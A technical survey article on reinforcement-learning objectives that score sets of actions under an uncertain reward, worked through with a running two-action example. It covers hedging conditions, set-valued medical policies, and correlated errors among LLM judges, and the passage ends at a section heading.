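# Objectives over sets of actions in reinforcement learning, and hedging when the reward is uncertain

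## One action, a set of actions and an uncertain reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour those that earn more. Developers use it to train programs that play games or control robots, and to refine large language models after their first training on text. The standard objective scores one action at a time by its expected reward. Under this objective, at least one of the best policies always picks the same action in a given situation.

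That is awkward when several different answers would be worth having, such as when a request is ambiguous or when a program will generate a hundred candidates and test them all. Between 2022 and 2026, several research groups proposed objectives that score a set of actions together, by a rule other than a plain average, and treat the reward function as uncertain. Under these objectives, a policy that spreads its probability over several actions can score strictly higher than any policy that always chooses the same one.

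### Why expected reward favours a single action

The simplest setting for the argument is the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward, and the episode ends. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, with each action treated as a separate arm.) *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a language model on single answers fits this setting. The prompt is the situation, the complete answer is the action, and the reward is the score that a checker or a scoring model gives the answer.

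A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action and stochastic if it does not. A reward function R gives each action a number saying how good it is. In a single situation with actions a₁ to aₖ, the expected reward of a policy π is

π(a₁)R(a₁) + π(a₂)R(a₂) + … + π(aₖ)R(aₖ).

A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the actions' values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Suppose three actions are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its expected reward is 0.65. Moving probability to the best action raises the expected reward, which reaches 0.9 when the policy always takes that action. If two actions tie for best, any mixture of the two earns the same as either alone. A stochastic policy can therefore match the best deterministic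 one but never beat it. When there are many situations, the same argument applies to each one separately.

This result also holds when actions affect later situations. The model for that case is the Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and moves the system to a new state. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, credit Bellman's 1957 work with the general result that every such process has a deterministic policy that is no worse than any other.

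The result concerns the policy that training should end with. During training, a learner that does not yet know the values of its actions still has to try some that look inferior, and most methods do this. But their target is the deterministic optimum, and GX-Chen and colleagues list three problems this causes. A language model loses the variety it had before this stage of training, a scientific search misses rare solutions, and a policy that fits an imperfect reward too closely produces worse output. A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomness. This keeps the policy stochastic, but the optimal policy then gives some probability to every action, including very bad ones.

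### Two reward functions and one draw

When the reward is uncertain, a reward distribution, ρ, assigns probabilities to whole reward functions, each of which may be the right one. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two actions, A and B. The right reward function gives 1 for A and 0 for B with probability 0.75, and 1 for B and 0 for A with probability 0.25. Both are one-hot rewards, meaning that each gives 1 for a single action and 0 for all others. This could represent a query that three in four users mean in one sense and the rest in another.

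Let p be the probability that the policy takes A. If it takes only one action, its expected reward is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p, which rises steadily to 0.75 at p = 1. A policy that matched the odds by taking A three times in four would get only 0.625. Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make mixing worthwhile, because averaging the two reward functions gives a single function worth 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the policy's expected reward is again a weighted average of fixed values.

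### The general objective

The second change is to draw several actions and score them together. The set size n is the number of actions; some papers write M or k for it. A set function f turns their n rewards into one score. The general objective, for one situation, is then

J(π) = E over R from ρ, and over Y₁, …, Yₙ from π, of f(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ)).

To evaluate the formula, we draw a reward function from ρ, draw n actions independently from the policy, and score all n actions with that same reward function. We then apply f to the n rewards and average the result over many repetitions. If there are several situations, we also average over them.

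With the maximum as f, this is the expected reward of the best action in the set, under a reward function that is itself uncertain. The maximum makes sense if a selector (a person, a test or another model) will pick the best action out of the set after seeing it. For the running example with n = 2, the set scores 0 in only two cases. Either A is right and both draws are B, which has probability 0.75(1 − p)², or B is right and both draws are A, which has probability 0.25p². The objective is therefore

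J(p) = 1 − 0.75(1 − p)² − 0.25p².

Always taking A (p = 1) still scores 0.75, because a second copy of A succeeds or fails exactly when the first does. Taking A with probability 0.75 scores 0.8125, which is now the higher score, although this policy scored lower under a single draw.

The objective above applies one reward function to the whole set, so a second copy of A succeeds only if the first does, just as repeating a wrong guess doesn't make it right. If a new reward function were drawn for each copy of A, as with a slot machine whose payout is random, two copies would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.25², about 0.94, and repeating A would be an excellent plan.

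Because the two draws are independent, they coincide in 62.5% of cases at p = 0.75, and the second then adds nothing. A coordinated set, in which a later action can avoid repeating an earlier one, would contain both A and B and score 1.

Neither change is enough alone. If one reward function is known to be right, no set can contain anything better than the best action, so a policy that always takes that action remains optimal even when f is the maximum. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) makes this point for any finite number of draws. If f is the mean, the objective is the expected average of n independent rewards, which equals the expected reward of one draw, so the problem "reduces exactly to standard RL" (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

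### Where the objective came from

*Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims, 2008) studies a problem with the same structure in web search. Its example is the query "jaguar", which means different things to different users. In the model, a user sees k documents and generates a payoff of 1 by clicking on any of them or 0 by leaving. Each type of user corresponds to a reward function, the population of users to the reward distribution, and the payoff to the maximum reward over the set. The accepted theory ranked each document by its own probability of relevance, on the assumption that one document's relevance carries no information about another's. Radlinski and colleagues objected that a user who has no interest in one page about jaguar cars is less likely to want other pages about the cars, so the list should not fill up with them. Their algorithms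 use clicks to learn a ranking of distinct documents, which is a coordinated set rather than independent draws from a stochastic policy.

The version with independent draws reached policy-gradient learning, the family of methods that adjust a policy step by step in the direction that raises its score, through the objective that its inventors named ReMax. Nishimori and colleagues trace it to a 2022 preprint by Sotetsu Koyamada, Paavo Parmas and others, an early form of their own paper. The preprint scored a whole tree of possible continuations by the best total reward at the end of any branch, and it relied on a simulator that could return to earlier states. Its subject was exploration: how a learner comes to try actions that do not yet look best, without a bonus for doing so. (An unrelated method, *ReMax* (2023), has the same name; it makes the training of language models on human feedback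 cheaper.)

In 2025 Hamid and colleagues introduced the term "set reinforcement learning" for objectives that cannot be reproduced by scoring each sequence of actions separately, which excludes the mean. Their own f multiplies the average reward of the set by a measure of its diversity, so the variety comes from that measure and does not depend on uncertainty about the reward. *Set Reinforcement Learning*, a later note by Hamid, Orney and colleagues, applies the framework to language models. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and f scores them jointly. When f is the maximum, the note equates the objective with pass@n, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds.

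Three papers then brought sets and multiple reward functions together in 2026. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, May 2026) uses rewards with several components, such as the separate test cases of a programming task. The method draws random weights for the components, finds the best answer in the set under each weighting, and averages those best scores. The model writes the answers in a set one after another in a single output, so each can differ from those before it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues randomise the weights in training because a varied pool of answers gives a later search more to work with, even when that search will use one fixed weighting. They do not assume that the final weighting is unknown.

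The paper by GX-Chen and colleagues followed in June. It presented the general objective above and called it ROSA, for "Randomized Objectives, Set Actions". Its central proposal is that diversity is the rational response to uncertainty about the reward, whether because the request is ambiguous or because the scoring model is imperfect. The finished ReMax paper appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

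The two groups agree that ROSA with the maximum and ReMax are the same objective in the bandit setting, but they want different policies from it. For Nishimori and colleagues, the uncertainty is the learner's ignorance, which shrinks as data come in, and the policy should end up deterministic. GX-Chen and colleagues want a policy that is still stochastic after training, because users may still want different things. Nishimori and colleagues also count the objective of Vector Policy Optimization as a special case of ReMax. This is correct for the scoring rule, since random weights are one way to generate a reward distribution, but Vector Policy Optimization doesn't draw its actions independently, as ReMax does.

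### Set-valued policies in medicine

An older line of work also returns several actions, but to leave room for the user's judgement. Milani Fard and Pineau, in the work cited above, which first appeared in 2011, wanted decision support for doctors, who would not accept a system that prescribes a single treatment. Their "non-deterministic policy" maps each state to a non-empty set of actions, and the user may take any of them. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, renamed it a set-valued policy because the mapping from states to sets is deterministic. Such a policy assigns no probabilities to actions, so it is not a stochastic policy in the sense used here.

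Both papers also score a set differently, by its worst member, so that the guarantee holds whichever action the doctor picks. Tang and colleagues require this worst-case value to be at least (1 − ζ) times the best achievable value, where ζ is a margin between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. They applied the method to records of patients with sepsis in intensive care, with 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs as the actions. Two doses may do equally well on survival, the usual reward, but differ in side effects that the reward leaves out and the doctor can weigh.

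The two approaches give different results on the running example. The expected rewards are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. With a margin of 10%, an action needs an expected reward of at least 0.675 to enter the set, so the set-valued policy returns A alone. B enters only once ζ reaches two thirds, and the set of A and B then has a value of 0.25, the value of its worse member. Under the maximum, with one reward function for the whole set, the same pair has a value of 1. Adding actions to a set can only lower its worst-case score or leave it unchanged, so the margin is what allows larger sets. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that treating whole sets as actions and applying ordinary value learning to them produces the usual single best action.

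In a web navigation task run by Milani Fard and Pineau, people who received hints from their action sets outperformed both unaided people and the computer alone, which suggests that a human selector can add knowledge the model lacks. They also described, but left to future work, the case in which the data are too sparse to tell which action is best. In that case, the system should offer a small set that almost surely includes the best action, assuming the user can recognise it.

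## Deciding whether to commit to one action or to offer several

In the running example, taking A with probability 3/4 is worse than always taking A if the system acts once, but better if it acts twice and only the better result counts. So the choice between committing (putting all probability on one action) and hedging (spreading it over actions that are best under different reward functions) depends on how people will use the actions as well as on the uncertainty. The answers to four questions determine which to choose, and a "no" to any of them is a reason to commit.

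1. Will the system draw more than one action? With a single draw, the action with the highest expected reward, here called the favourite, is always among the best choices.
2. Will a selector pick the best action afterwards? If someone takes one from the set at random, the score is the mean, and the set is worth no more than a single draw.
3. Are the actions that nobody picks harmless? Rejected drafts of a program cost only computing time. If a doctor gives a patient two drugs, both act, and the maximum is the wrong score.
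4. Could another action beat the favourite? Some other action must earn strictly more than the favourite under reward functions that have positive probability.

A designer can answer the questions about drawing, selection and harm before describing the uncertainty in the reward. But whether another action could beat the favourite depends on the reward distribution, and the best-of-n objective has an exact test for this.

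### The exact condition for the best-of-n objective

Suppose a policy always takes action a, and we move a small probability ε from a to another action b. Among n independent draws, with n at least 2, the chance that exactly one is b is about nε, and the chance of more than one is far smaller. A set with a single b in it still contains a, so its score is the larger of R_a and R_b, where it would otherwise have been R_a. The score goes up where b is better and stays the same where b is worse. The objective therefore rises, per unit of probability moved, at the rate

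n · E[max(R_b − R_a, 0)],

where the expectation runs over the reward functions in ρ. The expectation is the marginal improvement that b brings to a set that already contains a.

With n ≥ 2, this rate can't be negative, because a copy of a remains in the set and nothing is lost when b turns out worse. With n = 1, the draw of b replaces a, so the rate is E[R_b] − E[R_a], which includes the losses as well as the gains and can be negative.

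In the running example, B beats A by 1 with probability 0.25, so the rate for n = 2 is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B raises the objective from 0.75 to about 0.7549.

A positive rate proves that committing to a is not optimal. If the rate is zero for every b, committing to a is optimal because the objective is concave. It never curves upwards along a straight line between two policies, so a policy that no small change can improve is the best one overall. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of concavity. For each distinct value x of a fixed reward function, let Q be the probability that a single draw earns at most x. Q is linear in the policy's probabilities, and all n draws earn at most x with probability Qⁿ, which is a convex function of Q. The expected maximum equals the largest value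 minus the sum, over all smaller values x, of Qⁿ times the gap between x and the next larger value, so it is concave. Averaging over reward functions keeps it concave.

Tong and colleagues study a learner that imagines n draws before trying one action and has normally distributed beliefs about each action, but the proof needs only finite expected rewards. They also show that the slope of the objective with respect to an action's probability is n times that action's expected improvement over the other n − 1 draws, plus a term shared by all actions. If the policy always takes a, the other draws are all a, which gives the rate above.

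So for n of at least 2, committing to a is optimal exactly when no other action has a positive probability of beating a, whatever the actions' average rewards. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate this with two arms. The first always gives a reward of 2, and the second gives α with probability 1/α and nothing otherwise, so its average is always 1. When α is at most 2, the second arm can't beat the first, and the best policy for two draws never takes it. When α exceeds 2, the best policy sometimes takes the second arm. At α = 10 it does so with probability of about 31%, which raises the objective from 2 to about 2.25, even though the second arm's average is half the first's. The optimal policy with an entropy bonus depends only on the averages. At the bonus strength they plot, it takes the second arm with probability of about 27% at every α, even when α is at most 2 and the arm can't improve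 the objective.

Real uncertainty nearly always meets the condition. Under the normal beliefs that Tong and colleagues assume, every action has some chance of beating every other, so committing is never optimal. In practice, the obstacle to hedging is more often one of the other three questions, or a gain too small to matter. The condition also doesn't determine which actions should share the probability. If A, B and C are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, then C can beat A, but the best policy for two independent draws never takes C, because drawing A or B adds more.

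Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that Vector Policy Optimization helps most when the components of the reward favor different responses. They also tested it on prompts from UltraFeedback, using five scores from one reward model that rose and fell almost together. When they compared the best answer out of many, the method matched or did worse than ordinary training, although it still gained more from extra attempts than any other method.

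### Hedging without risk aversion

In finance, a hedge is an investment that reduces risk by offsetting possible losses on another. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu, in *Hedging as Reward Augmentation in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, extend this idea beyond money. They value a situation by its certain equivalent, the sure amount that an agent would accept in its place. The value of a hedge is the rise in the certain equivalent beyond what the added reward would be worth alone. In one of their examples, two players toss a coin to decide between fencing and golf, and the loser of the match pays $1,000. One player wins at fencing with probability 0.9 and at golf with probability 0.3. For this player, with the assumed degree of risk aversion, agreeing to play the other sport as well has a hedging value of about $130.

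Hedging has no value to a risk-neutral player, who cares only about the expected amount. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu prove this for any added reward, provided that rewards are additive and the agent's policy stays fixed.

The best-of-n objective is also risk-neutral, since it averages scores without penalizing their spread. Hedging still improves the expected score because the selector discards the worse action, so only b's good outcomes count. Hedging can even add risk. In the example with the arm that gives 10 one time in ten, always taking the safe arm gives 2 for certain, while the best policy for two draws scores 0 about 9% of the time, when both draws land on the risky arm and it gives nothing.

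### Independent draws and coordinated sets

The running example gives these scores for two actions:

| Way of choosing | One action used | Best of two |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Independent draws, A with probability 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.8125 |
| Coordinated pair {A, B} | 0.5, if someone picks at random | 1 |

The coordinated pair has the highest score in the right-hand column, and it involves no randomness. More generally, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that the expected score is linear in the probabilities that a policy gives to whole sets, so a policy does best by putting all its probability on optimal sets. The same argument, applied to actions instead of sets, favours a single action under expected reward.

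Independent draws need randomness only because each follows the same rule without access to the others. A deterministic rule would return the same action every time, so getting two different actions requires randomising, which sometimes produces duplicates. Five independent draws from an even mixture score 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, which is still less than the coordinated pair scores.

Independent draws capture a smaller share of the possible gain when the alternative is less likely. If B is right with probability δ, below one half, and A is right otherwise, committing to A scores 1 − δ. The coordinated pair gains δ over that. The best policy for two independent draws gains only δ², because it draws B rarely and benefits only when B is also right. For δ = 0.25 the gains are 0.25 and 0.0625. For δ = 0.01 they are 0.01 and 0.0001, which makes independent hedging hardly worthwhile.

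For coordinated sets, the hedging condition compares a new action with the best member of the set instead of the favourite, so adding an action helps if it has a positive probability of beating everything already there. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove a version of this for their own randomly weighted objective. They call a response supported if it is the single best one under some weighting. Adding a missing supported response always raises the value of a set. The optimal set contains every supported response if there is room for them all. Otherwise, it has no duplicates, and enlarging the set always raises the best achievable score.

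The best single action may not belong to the best set. Suppose the running example has a third action, C, a compromise worth 0.8 whichever reward function is right. For a single draw, C is the best choice, ahead of A at 0.75. But the best coordinated pair is {A, B}, which scores 1, while {A, C} scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95.

If the two actions are drawn independently, the best policy includes C again. It chooses A about 43% of the time, B about 8% and C about 49%, and scores about 0.87. C guards against drawing the same specialised action twice. GX-Chen and colleagues state that the optimal policy under the maximum spreads its probability over the actions that are optimal under each reward function. They prove this for one-hot rewards, where no compromise exists. With graded rewards, however, a compromise action such as C can receive the most probability even though it is not the best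 under any reward function.

GX-Chen and colleagues defend independent draws by listing the drawbacks of coordinating a language model's answers within a single output, as Vector Policy Optimization does. The prompt must specify the format and the number of answers, the model must follow it reliably enough for a program to separate the answers, and a large set makes the output very long. Independent draws can run in parallel and need no special prompt. GX-Chen and colleagues add that researchers still dispute whether sequential generation helps current language models.

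A model that can coordinate its answers may still not do so. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that writes several answers in one output but scores them all by one fixed weighting. One test was a maze with gold near one corner and diamonds near another, where the step limit let a route reach only one of these corners before the exit. They measured how far apart the routes were in their rewards for completion, gold, diamonds and avoiding lava. The average distance was 0.19 with the fixed weighting, which gave the model no reason to cover both corners, and 1.01 with their method's random weightings.

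### A selector who makes mistakes

The coordinated pair {A, B} scores 1 only if the selector always recognises the right action. If the selector instead picks the right one with probability q, averaged over the cases where A is right and the cases where B is, the pair scores q and beats committing to one action only if q exceeds 0.75.

That threshold is the success rate of a selector who always picks A. The pair therefore helps only if the selector has information that the policy lacked. A user who typed an ambiguous query usually has such information, and a test suite gets it by running each candidate program. A second model with the same information as the first can do no better than always picking A.

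Independent draws are more demanding, because they sometimes give the selector no choice. With A at 0.75, both draws are A with probability 0.5625, and the result is then right 75% of the time. Both are B with probability 0.0625, and the result is right 25% of the time. The remaining 37.5% of sets contain both actions. The total is

0.5625 × 0.75 + 0.0625 × 0.25 + 0.375q = 0.4375 + 0.375q,

which exceeds 0.75 only if q is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

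The higher threshold arises because the 0.75/0.25 policy is optimal for a perfect selector and takes B too often for a fallible one. If ε is the probability of B, the value for a general q is

0.75 + (2q − 1.5)ε − (2q − 1)ε².

For small ε, the middle term determines the sign, and it is positive when q exceeds 0.75. A policy optimised for the actual q therefore has the same threshold as the coordinated pair, but it gains much less.

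| Selector's accuracy q | Always A | Pair {A, B} | Independent, A at 0.75 | Independent, best for this q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 (never B) |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.738 | 0.754 (B at 8%) |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.778 (B at 19%) |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 (B at 25%) |

When the selector's accuracy q is 0.8, a system trained for a perfect selector does worse than one that never hedges. Designers can easily train for a perfect selector by mistake, because taking the maximum in the training objective means assuming perfect selection. They could guard against this by measuring q on cases where the right answer is known.

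The same arithmetic can include a small burden on the selector, such as the effort of reading a second answer. If that effort reduces the pair's value by d, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, the pair is worth q − d, and offering it is better only if q exceeds 0.75 + d.

### Asking first

A system that faces an ambiguous request can also ask what the user means. Suppose that the delay and annoyance of asking reduce the reward by c, and that the reply removes the ambiguity. The system then takes the right action and receives a reward of 1 − c. In the running example, asking is better than committing if c is below 0.25, and better than two independent draws with a perfect selector if c is below 0.1875. It is better than the coordinated pair only if c is below 1 − q, which is 0.1 when the selector is right 90% of the time.

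Asking a question and offering a pair of actions help for the same reason, which is that both delay the final choice until someone who knows the right reward function can make it. If neither carries a penalty and both work perfectly, each raises the score from 0.75 to 1. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu distinguish hedging from observing an uncertain quantity before a decision. The benefit of observing is called the value of information, and in the running example it is 0.25, the most that any question about the user's meaning could add to the score.

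The choice between offering a set of actions and asking a question can depend on three practical differences. First, a set has to contain the right action, while a question can cover many meanings without an action for each. If a request has ten equally likely meanings, each with its own right action, committing to one action succeeds 10% of the time and offering a coordinated pair succeeds 20% of the time, even with a perfect selector. One open question can identify the intended meaning, with a penalty of c for asking. Second, asking avoids taking any action before the answer arrives, which matters if unpicked actions do harm. Third, asking requires someone who already knows the answer. A user can say which sense of a word they meant, but often nobody can say which of two untested programs will pass, and the only way to find out is to produce both and run them.

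Some people recognise what they want only when they see it. They may reply unreliably to a question but choose reliably between two finished answers. If their reply is right with probability r and the system follows it, asking is worth r − c, compared with q − d for offering the pair.

### Whether diversity costs expected reward

GX-Chen and colleagues state that their framework, ROSA, produces diversity "without sacrificing expected reward". In their comparison of methods, they say that ROSA's optimum also maximizes expected reward, but that the optimum with an entropy bonus does not. The running example shows when their claim about ROSA is true.

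When A and B are equally likely to be right, each has an expected reward of 0.5, so every mixture of the two also earns 0.5 on a single draw. If the better of two draws counts, the even mixture earns 0.75 on average and committing earns 0.5. The claim holds exactly here, and hedging does not lower the expected reward of a single draw. The same is true for any number of equally likely one-hot reward functions, for which GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the even mixture is the unique optimum.

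In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems with four equally weighted reward functions, each of which gave 1 for a correct answer within its own range of lengths. The trained model produced answers in all four ranges and was as accurate overall as a model trained in the ordinary way. A correct answer in any range earned the same reward when averaged across the four functions, so varying the length did not lower that average.

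The claim fails when the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The best policy for two draws has an expected reward of 0.625 on a single draw, a sixth less than the 0.75 from always taking A. The loss grows with the set size, because the best policy moves towards an even mixture, which has an expected reward of 0.5. This exception follows from the optimal policy that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for unequal probabilities, but they do not mention it in their general statement. A diverse policy matches the best expected reward on a single draw only if every action it takes ties for the highest expected reward.

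The size of the loss matters when a system is used both for single draws and for pairs. Compared with always taking A, the 0.75/0.25 policy gains 0.0625 when a perfect selector picks from two draws and loses 0.125 when someone uses a single draw, so it breaks even if one use in three is a single draw. The tradeoff is worse when B is right less often. If B is right 1% of the time, the best policy for two draws gains 0.0001 on pairs and loses 0.0098 on single draws.

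Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that if a model gives only one answer and the evaluation uses a known weighting of the reward's components, training directly on that weighting is reasonable. They also say that their method gives up some success on single attempts and is meant for systems that search through many candidates. Ordinary training is still enough for a single answer when the weighting is unknown, because they show that with a set size of one their objective reduces to ordinary training on the average weighting. Their experiments on a reading task with questions that combine several facts are consistent with this. They trained one model on single answers with a fixed weighting and another on single answers with random weightings, and the best of 30 answers scored 0.728 for both.

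## Describing the uncertainty as a distribution over reward functions

In the running example, A is right with probability 0.75 because three in four users mean the query in that sense. The same number could describe a designer who is 75% sure that everyone wants A, or a panel of four judges in which three favour A. The best-of-n objective leads to the same policy in all three cases because it depends only on the probabilities. But designers would estimate the probabilities differently in each case, and different information would change them.

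### What the probabilities stand for

GX-Chen and colleagues apply their framework to ambiguous requests, tasks with several valid answers, a true reward that nobody knows exactly, and panels of unreliable judges. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues add rewards with several components to this list.

| Source | One reward function represents | Its probability is | What would remove the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
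| Users who want different things | One type of user | The share of users of that type | Learning what this user wants |
| Ignorance about one true reward | One hypothesis about it | A degree of belief | More data about the true reward |
| Judges or reward models that disagree | One judge's scores | The chance that this judge is right | Trusted labels for the disputed cases |
| Several valid answers | One valid answer | The designer's choice | Nothing, since all the answers are right |
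| A reward with several components | One weighting of them | Usually the designer's choice | Fixing the weighting |

More data about users in general doesn't remove the first kind of uncertainty. A million more queries might show that the share of users who mean A is 0.74, but the next user could still mean either. Evidence does reduce uncertainty about a single true reward, so the designer should use it to narrow the distribution and retrain.

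GX-Chen and colleagues call the randomness over reward functions "epistemic", meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. The word doesn't fit when several answers are valid. If five ways of reversing a list in Python all work, no knowledge is missing. To make the policy cover all five, the designer gives probability 1/5 to each of five reward functions, each of which rewards only one way. These probabilities specify the mix of answers the designer wants.

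The scale of a reward function matters as much as its probability. Under the best-of-n objective, tripling all the rewards of one function has the same effect as tripling its weight. Suppose A is right with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. If a satisfied user gives a reward of 1 under A and 3 under B, the two cases matter equally, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. Designers who combine several reward models therefore need to put their scores on a common scale first.

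Chance variation in one judge's scores needs separate treatment. If a judge scores the same answer 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the higher score of two identical copies averages 0.75, although neither copy is better. Scoring each answer several times and averaging the scores before taking the maximum shrinks this false gain.

### Which actions succeed together

Suppose actions A and B each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If they always succeed together, B adds nothing, and the higher of the two rewards averages 0.5. That average rises to 0.75 if they succeed independently and to 1 if exactly one succeeds every time. In general, at least one succeeds with probability P(A) + P(B) − P(both), which here equals 0.75 − 0.25r, where r is the correlation between the two rewards. Each action's probability of success is the same in every case, so the averages differ only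 because of the joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of each combination of rewards.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates the same point with a coin. Two agents both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss. The first believes the coin has a fixed bias and the tosses are independent, so it gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000. The second believes the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, so it gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 3. Testing their predictions for single tosses cannot distinguish the two agents. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that predictions can be optimal for each single outcome and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

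Drawing a whole reward function at once avoids overstating the benefit of rewording an answer, provided that each function scores near-copies alike. If each answer's reward were instead drawn separately, from its own estimated average and margin of error, then among twenty near-copies of one answer that is right with probability 0.5, at least one would almost certainly seem to succeed.

### What votes on pairs of answers leave open

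Much of the data on what people want consists of votes between two answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) learns a distribution over reward functions from such votes without knowing who cast them. The distribution is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the reward functions that rank the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The collection of reward functions can be small, since a number proportional to 1/ε is enough to reach an average squared error of ε.

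However, Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many distributions can fit the same votes. Suppose that annotators split evenly on every pair among three answers, A, B and C. Those votes could come from a population in which half rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, or from one in which all six possible rankings are equally common. The pair {A, C} contains everyone's favourite in the first population, but the favourite of only two thirds of people in the second.

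Recording which votes came from the same person would show which population is the real one, but collecting more anonymous votes would not. In the population with two rankings, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the population with six, only a third of them do. Asking people to pick a favourite from the full list would also work, and it more directly measures what the best-of-n objective needs. Pairwise calibration concerns only the order of answers, so designers must still decide how much better one answer is than another.

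### Judges and reward models that share their errors

A common way to represent uncertainty is with an ensemble. The designer trains several reward models, or uses several language models as judges, and gives each the same probability. This works only if the members are wrong in different cases. Suppose A is right with probability 0.75 and B otherwise, but every member always scores A higher. The ensemble then gives B zero probability, so the policy commits to A and misses the gain of 0.25 from a coordinated pair.

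Recent measurements show that language models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the resulting loss in accuracy.

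The usual summary is the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is now the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to a panel of 21 judges that labels e-commerce data. Many of the judges were the same model family with a different prompt or setting. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to judges that choose the better of two responses.

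| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and small models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, which is a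 different kind of judge.

Mixing strong and weak models did make errors less correlated. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Part of the spread that weak judges add to a reward distribution is error, so they should get less weight than strong ones.

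The evidence suggests that reward models trained on human preferences share biases because many of them learn from the same few datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of answers in the training data of widely used reward models. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the style of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families because popular preference datasets contain so much text from those models.

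Disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal these shared errors. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on one frozen base model and trained on the same data still gave noticeably different scores. These differences are compatible with any amount of shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and a part specific to that judge. Disagreement depends only on the judge-specific parts, and averaging over J judges divides the variance of those parts by J but leaves the shared part unchanged.

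Afrin and Shihab also prove that analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better. To find the error, the designer needs an outside check, such as running a program or asking people whose labels the designer trusts.

Such a check can correct the reward distribution. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. When that panel is unanimous, a designer should leave about 9% of the probability for answers that none of the judges chose.

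Split votes need a correction too. Suppose that eight of ten judges choose A and two choose B, that either A or B is right, and that each judge is right 70% of the time. If the errors were independent, the odds for A would be (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1, and B's probability would be 0.6%. Counting the ten judges as 3.5 reduces the exponent from 6 to 2.1 and the odds to about 6 to 1, which raises B's probability to 14%. This discount is only rough, since Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority is right. Adding B to the set can gain at most B's probability, so assuming independence could lead a designer to drop an alternative worth keeping.

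### Averaging too early

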